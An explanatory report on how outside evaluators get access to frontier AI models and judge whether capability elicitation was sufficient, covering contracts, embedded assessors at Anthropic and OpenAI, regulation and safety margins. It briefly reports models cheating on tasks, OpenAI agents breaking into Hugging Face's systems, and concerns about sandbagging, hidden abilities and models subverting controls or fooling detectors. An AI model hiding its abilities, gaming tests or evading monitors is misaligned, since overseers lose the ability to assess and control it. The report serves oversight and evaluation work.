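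Researchers disagree about how dangerous fine-tuning access is. Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, as the riskiest kind of access, but Charnock and colleagues think that AL2, which includes fine-tuning, is unlikely to pose significant security risks. They probably disagree partly because they imagine different setups. Evaluators who could change the model that customers use might plant a backdoor in it. If they instead train a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards, customers are unaffected, and the remaining danger is that someone misuses the copy. A helpful-only model, which Charnock and colleagues already include at AL1, poses a similar danger.

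Weight theft would be the worst outcome, since the thief could use and modify the model indefinitely. In 2023, Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model, which soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Elicitation rarely requires researchers to download the weights.

Outside evaluations take up staff time, often just before a release, because somebody has to set up the access, watch for misuse and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and using standard terms instead of negotiating each time. The security measures also need staff, so a developer needs more people to provide deeper access safely.

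### Interfaces, enclaves and visits

The most practical protection is a controlled interface. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and evaluators send requests to run a prompt, train a copy or return certain activations. This prevents a simple download like the one in the LLaMA case, but someone with enough outputs can still train an imitation, and detailed activations or gradients may let them reconstruct parts of the model.

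Some of the restrictions that Hurel and colleagues propose for such interfaces would hinder elicitation. They suggest limiting API access, tailoring it to a defined task, and banning data logging that could help someone copy the model. Evaluators working by hand need many queries, can't know in advance which tool or setting they will try next, and have to keep transcripts to find out what went wrong. A developer could approve a total token budget and a list of evaluators instead of each type of request, and require the evaluators to delete the transcripts after an agreed period.

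A secure enclave is protected hardware in which a program can run without the machine's owner seeing its data. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, considered it the most promising way to keep a model's weights and other inputs private, but didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved has to be online at the same time. Another option, computing directly on encrypted data, was far from ready for modern language models.

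Evaluators could also work at the developer's offices, where the company controls the machines and can check who enters. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this in principle but call it "currently unfeasible", mainly because governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors in and no international body exists to oversee them. Companies can still invite evaluators. A visit suits a short inspection of a model's internals better than weeks of elicitation, because for elicitation the team would have to set up its scaffolds, transcript readers and test tasks on the developer's machines.

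Developers will also share more with evaluators whose security is good. METR described its security measures in February 2026. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating the model can generate or see its outputs. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, checks the background of new staff, and has its security tested at least once a year. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an auditor examines the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time, but not how well they work over several months.

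Such secrecy hinders elicitation. If only four people can see a model's transcripts, a colleague who fixed a problem in another model can't read them and recognise the same problem.

### Keeping test tasks from the developer

Evaluators also have information to protect. If a developer sees the test tasks, the tasks may end up in the training data, and the next model could memorize the answers. Tasks about weapons or hacking may contain dangerous information. The scoring method can also be worth hiding, because a developer that knows it could train a model to score well without making it better or safer.

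Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in terms of overlapping sets of information:

what the developer keeps private ∩ what the evaluator needs ≠ ∅

what the evaluator keeps private ∩ what the developer needs ≠ ∅

The symbol ∩ means the overlap, and ≠ ∅ means that the overlap isn't empty. If both lines are true, Bucknall and colleagues call the situation a mutual privacy problem. They argue that current arrangements neglect the evaluator's side in particular.

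To test the hacking ability of a helpful-only model, for example, an evaluator needs access to a version that the developer wants to keep private. The developer wants to read the prompts to make sure that nobody is planning a real attack, but the prompts contain the test tasks, so logging them can spoil the test.

When a model runs on the developer's servers, every task has to pass through them, which exposes the tasks to the developer. For this reason, OpenAI's o3 was tested on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, rather than the fully private one. A developer can promise not to store or train on the tasks, but the evaluator has no easy way to check.

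Manual elicitation increases the exposure, since the team may run each task hundreds of times and ask the developer's staff about errors. The team can limit this by using the development tasks for repeated runs and questions, and sending the test tasks only after the setup is finished. If a test task fails because of a broken tool, the team can try to reproduce the fault on a public task before asking for help.

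An enclave could in theory hide the tasks from the developer and the weights from the evaluators. The evaluators would still have to read the transcripts, so the enclave would need to release them. The developer might want to check the transcripts for its own secrets before their release, which would show it the tasks.

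## What developers grant and what the rules require

Since 2023, developers have given outside evaluators access to more versions of their models, more of the models' reasoning and more inside information. They have been slower to give up control over what evaluators publish. Developers grant most of this access under contracts and voluntary promises, and the law requires very little of it.

### Tests before release

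In 2023, ARC Evals (METR's former name) tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. ARC Evals couldn't fine-tune the model and didn't have access to the final version, which had a longer context window. It found the early versions ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources on their own. This was weak evidence about the released model, because fine-tuning or the longer context window might have fixed some of the failures.

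By 2025, outside testers had better access to different model versions but still had little time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final release candidates. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with o1, and expected that more elicitation effort would have raised their scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Later that year, Anthropic gave Apollo Research and UK AISI less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team can run its existing tests in that time and fix the first problems that appear, but METR had spent two to three engineer-weeks eliciting o1's capabilities.

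Evaluators got more access with GPT-5. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints, some of its own test results and versions with fewer safeguards. Groups working on hacking and biology ran the model both with and without safeguards. Several other groups could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also agreed not to retain any data from the tests where an evaluator needed this, which partly protects secret test tasks.

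Not every evaluator gets this. By default, OpenAI provides models that are public or ready for release, and it gives more access when a particular evaluation calls for it. An evaluator therefore has to know what access to ask for, and explain why it is needed, before seeing how the model fails.

### Taking the developer's word

To evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR ran tests, read the model's reasoning, and used other benchmark scores and a list of assurances that OpenAI provided. It had evaluated GPT-5 in a similar way.

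OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

The assurance about elicitation techniques is valuable to a small team because, if true, it means OpenAI's staff weren't getting far better results with a setup METR didn't know about. It is also easy for OpenAI to give. But it covers only what OpenAI knew, and "drastically" is a loose term. If OpenAI knew of four techniques that each added 4 percentage points, none would be drastic, but together they could add as much as 16 points. OpenAI could withhold all four and the assurance would still be true.

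The interface caused a smaller problem. METR's scaffold compares several possible actions at each step, but the interface had no setting for requesting several replies at once, so the scaffold used more tokens per action. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had ever used, and found that tokens beyond 5 million helped only modestly. The missing setting therefore probably didn't affect the result much. But with a smaller budget it could have lowered the score, and a reader who knew only that METR had "query access" would have had no way to tell.

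### What evaluators may publish

METR disclosed at the top of its post that it did this work under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. OpenAI says it reviews outside publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. That is reasonable, but a communications team also cares how the company looks, and readers can't see what the review changed.

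OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. One excerpt lets evaluators use their results in non-commercial research if OpenAI first approves the publication in writing. It also says that any model or version OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date is confidential, along with everything the model produced. A separate excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, and another lifts the confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

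These terms matter a great deal for capability elicitation because developers almost never release helpful-only models. When the public version is released, results from it become easier to publish, but results from the helpful-only version remain confidential. An evaluator may therefore have to publish its weaker evidence and keep its strongest evidence private.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using the models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results.

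METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, during a four-week assessment. They also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

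METR acknowledged weaknesses in this arrangement. Any company could leave without METR announcing it, up until the company approved the release of its information. Four companies took part, but readers can't tell whether a fifth dropped out after seeing its private report. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR was fairly reluctant to dispute removals because it depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

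### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR considerably more access than this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like" and explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The access is meant to let evaluators see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

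Getting there took some negotiation. NDTV, carrying a Reuters report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic is now developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
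| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

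Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. For example, if Anthropic cut a paragraph about the model's architecture, METR could write that the cut weakened its argument and that it saw no good reason for the cut. Readers would know about the dispute, although they couldn't judge who was right. This is a clear improvement on the Frontier Risk Report, where METR usually didn't mention redactions.

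SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and can publish only with permission. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. That is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient in the first review. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still chooses which evaluators get access.

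### Review or elicitation

Evaluators with deep access to Anthropic have publicly used it mostly to review the company's own work. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR's list of updates included five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. It also included two summaries of tests METR ran on new models before release, one on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model. The list leaves out some of METR's work, including the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

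A review can be useful without any new test runs. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the questions and the framing, which better prompts for the model wouldn't have fixed.

For the first of these reviews, in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. METR had measured the time horizons of several Claude models, but not specifically for that review. Elicitation and review were largely separate projects, and a person could do the review without using the model.

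An outside evaluator's elicitation doesn't have to be separate from the developer's. Suppose Anthropic reports that a model solved 30% of 50 hacking tasks. An outsider who has only the report can't do much with this number. An evaluator embedded with the team might be able to read the transcripts, notice that ten of the 35 failed runs ended with the same tool error, and ask the engineer who built the tool about it. If Anthropic then fixes the tool and reruns the tasks, the evaluator has improved the elicitation with a small fraction of the work of building a setup from scratch.

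OpenAI did something like this in 2025 with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. It fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI instead showed them its methods and results over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations, which changed the final fine-tuning process, and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

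Employee-like access can probably help elicitation quite a lot, mainly because evaluators can find out what the developer has already tried and talk to the people who tried it. The closed subjects hardly get in the way. Evaluators can improve a model's tools or prompt without knowing its architecture, though knowing it would help with experiments on the model's internals. Time may be the tighter limit, because six people who have to assess a company's risks, incidents and practices won't spend most of their week rebuilding scaffolds.

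It is too early to judge the new access by its results. Five days after Anthropic announced it, METR published a review of another section of the company's August report, but that is hardly enough time for the access to have made a difference.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. By 22 September, the company had set out four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

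OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of AI models). Their work is mostly about alignment and safeguards, so none of the four set out primarily to measure the most a model can do.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or about 100 person-weeks. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes four questions about whether models subvert the mechanisms meant to align and control them, including whether evaluations can bring out such behaviour. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but has agreed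 not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering.

Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can't publish anything based on what an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a safety test ran with the wrong reasoning setting, Apollo Research would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not publish what the engineer said.

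METR's first assessment comes closest to elicitation. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits, query checkpoints from the run, and repeat its "searches, analyses, and elicitation experiments". The methods are much the same as in capability elicitation, but METR will use them to find out what the model tends to do.

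Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms. From early December, its staff have six weeks of access to a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that is for internal use only. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they can read raw chains of thought, run some of their own tests and request more access. OpenAI decides whether to grant those requests, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. The staff need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI pays for the computing and provides the devices, and Transluce accepts no other payment.

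Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models, so the public wouldn't learn from Transluce if the internal model behaved much worse than the released ones. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings and can hear disputes about access.

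| Arrangement | Models and reasoning | Inside information | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | The model, an earlier checkpoint and their reasoning | OpenAI's assurances and some of its test scores | OpenAI approves the text |
| METR with four developers, February to March 2026 | Most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought | Capabilities, internal use, monitoring, pace of progress | Companies approve non-public facts but not the report |
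| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can use | Internal systems and staff | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, available reasoning | Relevant code, data and training results; approved staff | Own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence |
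| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought | Selected internal tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Own text; redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

Critics objected that this wasn't what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety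 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The critics seem to be right about employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still keep Altman's promise later. But Mowshowitz noticed that the company presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

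For capability elicitation, the difference between the two companies matters most in small practical problems. For example, an evaluator at Anthropic who can't get a tool to work can ask whoever built it, while an assessor at OpenAI may first have to get that person added to a list.

There is also a good argument for giving evaluators access much earlier. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A capable model can do damage inside the company developing it before any release test begins, so an evaluator who wants to know what it could do has to test it before then.

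### Duties and promises

The European Union comes closest to requiring any of this. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models, including by adversarial testing. Companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, but those that don't sign it must still evaluate these models.

Companies that sign agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimize the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. They must match the effort that relevant malicious users could realistically make, and the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users are likely to have. They are expected to consider techniques such as fine-tuning, prompting, scaffolds, tools and additional compute. These requirements are close to METR's reasoning in its 2024 guidelines, and they apply to the developer's own tests as well as to anyone else's.

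Signatories also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. These evaluators should get "appropriate" access, which the Code doesn't clearly define beyond a figure of at least 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a quarter of that time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transluce had six weeks at OpenAI, or about 30 business days before subtracting holidays.

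The companies owe all this to the EU's regulators. An evaluator that a company turns away can't use the Code to demand entry.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires less. When large developers release a new frontier model, they have to disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so. The requirement may put some pressure on companies that would rather not admit this, but it doesn't give evaluators any access.

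Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI calls its part a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor could assess those controls by checking who can use an unreleased model and who reads the alerts, without measuring what the model can do, so a company could keep its pledge without granting any of the access that elicitation needs.

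Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum publishes as a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Readers will then be able to see what Transluce lacked and compare its conditions with those of other evaluators who report the same way. But AEF-1 binds only those who adopt it, and an evaluator can't use it to get something the developer has refused.

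In practice, an evaluator's access depends mostly on its contract. A contract can grant strong rights, such as METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval, and still leave access for the next evaluation undecided. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

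## Judging whether the elicitation was sufficient

Evaluators eventually have to stop tuning the setup and decide what a low score means, however much access they have. They cannot prove that no better setup exists, but they can look for signs that something went wrong, estimate how much they may have missed, and limit their claims to what they tested.

### Warning signs in the results

METR's guidelines list patterns that should make evaluators suspect the elicitation was insufficient. One is a low success rate on easy tasks. Normally, a model solves nearly all of the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest. Suppose one model solves 90% of five-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 5% of day-long tasks, while another solves 40%, 35% and 5%. The first model seems to be reaching its limit. The second is probably failing easy tasks for some reason other than difficulty, such as a tool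 format it can't use. METR also expects a new model to follow instructions and use tools at least about as well as earlier generations did.

Large differences between runs of the same task are another warning sign. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The average of 3.3 describes none of these runs well. The instructions may have two reasonable interpretations, the agent may sometimes crash, or a lucky guess may earn a high score. Comparing the transcript of the run that scored 9 with one that scored 0 would probably reveal more about the cause than running the task another six times.

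Other signs concern the evaluators' own choices. A development score far above the test score suggests overfitting. If the total score falls a lot after evaluators exclude or rerun some attempts, METR treats this as evidence that the evaluators are gaming the evaluation, since repairing spurious failures shouldn't make a model look worse. That rule needs an exception now that models often cheat. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 legitimately fell by about half when METR stopped counting successes achieved by cheating.

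The absence of warning signs is only weak evidence that the elicitation was good. For example, if the scaffold manages memory badly, the longest tasks fail first, and the results look just like those of a model reaching its limit.

### Checking the procedure and signing off

METR recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is about as expected. If other teams have reached 60% with that model and a new team gets 35%, the new team should fix its setup before testing anything else. A normal score is less informative, because a newer model may need something that the old one didn't.

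METR also suggests testing the procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the team can recover a deliberately hidden ability. But researchers can only measure recovery up to a level they have already seen, so the test can't show whether the team would miss an ability that nobody has yet elicited.

At the end, METR asks evaluators to make two declarations:

- They know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and don't think another team is likely to do significantly better on the test tasks.
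- They believe that any safety margin they used is large enough to cover what the model could do with more elicitation, scale or time.

METR probably couldn't have made the first declaration about o1-preview, because many of the model's remaining failures looked fixable. But an inexperienced team might make that declaration in good faith because they know of no easy improvements, so readers also need to know who made it and what they tried.

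METR suggests testing the declarations later by having another team try to raise the score and by comparing projected performance with what agents actually achieve. If outsiders had easily beaten a team's scores in six of its last ten evaluations, readers would have good reason to discount the team's next declaration.

A third party can also check why the evaluators left each test failure uncorrected. A reason is acceptable if, for example, the failure never appeared on the development tasks, attempts to fix it there didn't work, or the fix didn't carry over to the test tasks.

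### Estimating a safety margin

A safety margin is an allowance for ability that the test missed or that people may bring out later. If a company has promised extra protections once a model scores 30%, and its model scores 20%, a 5-point margin leaves the model below the threshold but a 15-point margin puts it above. METR leaves the size of the margin to the evaluators.

One way to estimate it is to look at how much better elicitation has raised scores in the past. Percentage points are awkward for this, because a model at 90% can't gain another 30. Evaluators could use odds instead, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

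projected odds = measured odds × k

Here k is the factor by which better elicitation multiplied the odds in an earlier case. The table applies three improvements from earlier research to a new model that scores 10%:

| Earlier improvement | Change in score | k | What 10% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's own work on GPT-4 | 30% to 38% | 1.4 | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold to leading scaffold | 33% to 62% | 3.3 | 27% |
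| GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, plain setup to improved setup | 31% to 92% | 25 | 74% |

The projections range from 14% to 74%, so the choice of comparison matters more than the formula. All three cases also start from a fairly simple setup, so they probably overestimate what is left to gain after weeks of tuning. Better comparisons would be cases in which a careful team published a score and another team later raised it with the same model.

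Such cases are hard to find because later teams usually have newer models, as did the team that beat Google DeepMind's result on InterCode-CTF. OpenAI says that switching to Claude Code changed performance and cost on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, but gives no figures.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, had the same difficulty when they tried to show how a poor setup could reduce a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps. They had direct measurements for only three steps, each of which also changed the model, and estimated the other six from related experiments. Their illustration does show how small losses could compound. If each of nine weaknesses in a setup removes 10% of the remaining performance, only 39% (0.9⁹) of the original performance is left. This assumes that the losses are independent, which they often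 aren't.

Evaluators can also get some evidence of their own by giving a new team the finished setup and the development tasks for a week. A small margin is easier to defend if that team raises the score by 2 points than if it raises it by 15.

The margin needed also depends on how long it has to last. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can retest it every few months and add protections if scaffolds improve, so the margin only has to last until the next test. If the developer publishes the weights, the margin has to cover all future improvements, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

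### What an upper bound would require

Some safety arguments depend on a model being unable to cause serious harm, so they need an actual upper bound on what it can do. The most thorough way to get one is to fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks and then measure its performance on similar ones. The resulting score is a reliable upper bound only under three assumptions:

- Whatever holds the model back on the test tasks also holds it back on the training tasks.
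- The training examples or rewards are good enough to penalise the model for doing worse than it could.
- Training removes the behaviour that it penalises.

These assumptions can be false even if the model isn't deceiving anyone. Training often relies on human demonstrations of a task, but the best strategy for a model may be one that no person would use. An agent that can try 200 variations of an attack in an hour might do worse after learning to imitate an expert who carefully tries three. Reinforcement learning avoids the imitation, but the model still has to find better answers, and somebody has to recognise them.

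Demonstrations of long tasks are also expensive, so developers may have too few to change the model's behaviour much. And the training tasks may leave out the ones on which the model has an unhelpful habit. If developers randomly choose five of ten kinds of dangerous task for training, and the habit appears on only one kind, there is a 50% chance that the training leaves out that kind. They could train on all ten, but then they might teach the model the skill they wanted to measure.

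Training may also leave rare failures in place. If a model does worse than it could on five of 1,000 training tasks, correcting this barely changes its average result, so training creates little pressure to correct it. This hardly matters for an ordinary product, but it matters if a single success could be catastrophic.

Finally, a model may have abilities that developers can't train it to show. For example, a model might learn from its own experience over a month of work, although its developers can only train it on tasks lasting a few days. Fine-tuning on the short tasks might not reveal what it can do by the end of the month.

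Prompting a helpful-only model takes less work than fine-tuning it for each dangerous skill, but it relies on the earlier helpfulness training having removed the habits that lower scores. That is plausible for refusals, which are easy to provoke during training, but less certain for more unusual habits. For example, a model asked to get past a lie detector might imitate what a person would say instead of working out what would fool that particular detector.

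Nobody knows how often these problems occur in ordinary models. They are good reasons not to call a score an upper bound just because the evaluators used fine-tuning, but they don't show that the score is far too low.

### Claims about particular users

Many decisions don't require an upper bound on everything a model could do. For example, a developer may only need to know whether amateurs could use the model for a serious attack over the next six months. If the testers have more skill, time and money than those amateurs, and access to the same public tools, their failure is good evidence that the amateurs would fail too. When somebody publishes a better scaffold, the testers can download it and try again.

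However, the testers have to outdo the whole group of likely attackers, not just a typical member. If each attacker has a 2% chance of finding a method that works, a test team only as good as one attacker has the same 2% chance. But the chance that at least one of 100 independent attackers succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. A company can probably assemble a team that outdoes a few dozen amateurs, but not one that outdoes everyone who might download a published model.

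Evaluators also need to spend more than it might seem. If each attempt costs c, an average cost per success of C corresponds to a success rate of c/C. By the rule that zero successes in n runs give an upper bound of about 3/n, evaluators need:

n ≈ 3C/c failed runs, which cost about 3C

Evaluators have to spend about $30,000 on failed runs to show that a success would cost at least $10,000 on average, whatever the price of a single run. Spending about three times the claimed amount is affordable if the claim is about amateurs, but much less so if it is about governments, which have far larger budgets.

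Claims of this kind seem to be the right standard for most decisions about misuse. They don't cover what a model might do on its own initiative, where the assumptions about training still matter.

### What academic papers report

Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers, mostly from 2022 to early 2026, that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They used an AI model to extract details from the abstracts, and from the full text when they could get it (4,766 papers). For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest available at the time.

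They measured the difference on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The median gap across the 12,668 papers they could score was 10.45 points (the abstract gives 10.85). The typical paper therefore tested a model that was further behind the best model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet is behind Claude Opus 4.5, a gap of 7.9 points.

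The size of the gap depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Most papers don't give a date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52. Those papers may not be typical, since medical papers gave a date far more often than coding papers, but the true gap could easily be much smaller than 10 points.

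The gap also measures how old or weak the tested models were, and not how well researchers elicited them. A paper that tested the best model in the world with a terrible prompt would have a gap of zero. The figures on disclosure are more relevant to elicitation:

| What the full text reported | Share of papers to which it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
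| Date of the tests | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

A team may have elicited its model well without describing how, or described a bad prompt. But if a paper reports that a model failed at diagnosis but not whether reasoning was on, readers can't tell whether the result reflects the model's ability. Even so, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested.

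### What developers promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve developers' published safety policies for SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining why its elicitation methods are thorough enough, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five developers scored 0%.

The companies got lower grades for how well they account for later improvements, which is the purpose of a safety margin. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Ten of the twelve companies got 10% or less for monitoring outside changes, such as elicitation becoming cheaper.

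Regular retesting would partly make up for this. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying how often it would test, both by time and by increases in compute. Naver scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven developers scored 10% or less.

These grades cover written commitments, so a company with excellent elicitation and a vague policy would get a low grade. Stelling and colleagues also graded the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

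### What a report should disclose

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for papers that test AI models. They would have journals reject a paper that omits any of three items: the exact model version, whether its claim concerns the best models or a particular class of model, and whether reasoning was turned on. Reporting these three items would take about two sentences and would improve many short question-and-answer studies, but it isn't enough for an agent test, where the scaffold and budget can determine the result.

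OpenAI asks for more, with a list that covers the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods, and checks for problems such as cheating, refusals and sandbagging. It would also help to report how many hours people spent on tuning and what access they asked for but didn't get.

Imagine a report that concludes, "The model cannot break into a company network." These are the details behind it:

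| Item | Invented evaluation |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether a small criminal group could use the model to take over a company network |
| Tested version | Helpful-only version of the September release candidate, highest reasoning setting, filters off |
| Task and result | One simulated network without defenders; no successes in 60 attempts |
| Scaffold | Command line, Python and compaction |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per attempt, at a cost of about $50; the model still got further as the budget rose |
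| Tuning effort | Two engineers for four weeks, using 20 other tasks |
| Access limits | The developer refused a request for fine-tuning |
| Validity checks | Two people read every transcript and found no refusals, broken tools or signs of sandbagging; a reference model scored as expected |

The evaluators could support this statement instead:

"The helpful-only version of the September release candidate did not take over our simulated network in 60 attempts. With our scaffold and 50 million tokens per attempt, its success rate on this network is probably below 5%, so a success would cost at least about $1,000 in computing on average. The model was still making more progress with larger budgets, and we could not fine-tune it. It might succeed with more tokens, fine-tuning or a better scaffold. We did not test it on other networks or against defenders."

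This still doesn't answer the question about the criminal group, which might pay $1,000 to get into a company's network. With the same setup, the evaluators would need about 600 failed attempts instead of 60 to show that a success would cost at least $10,000.
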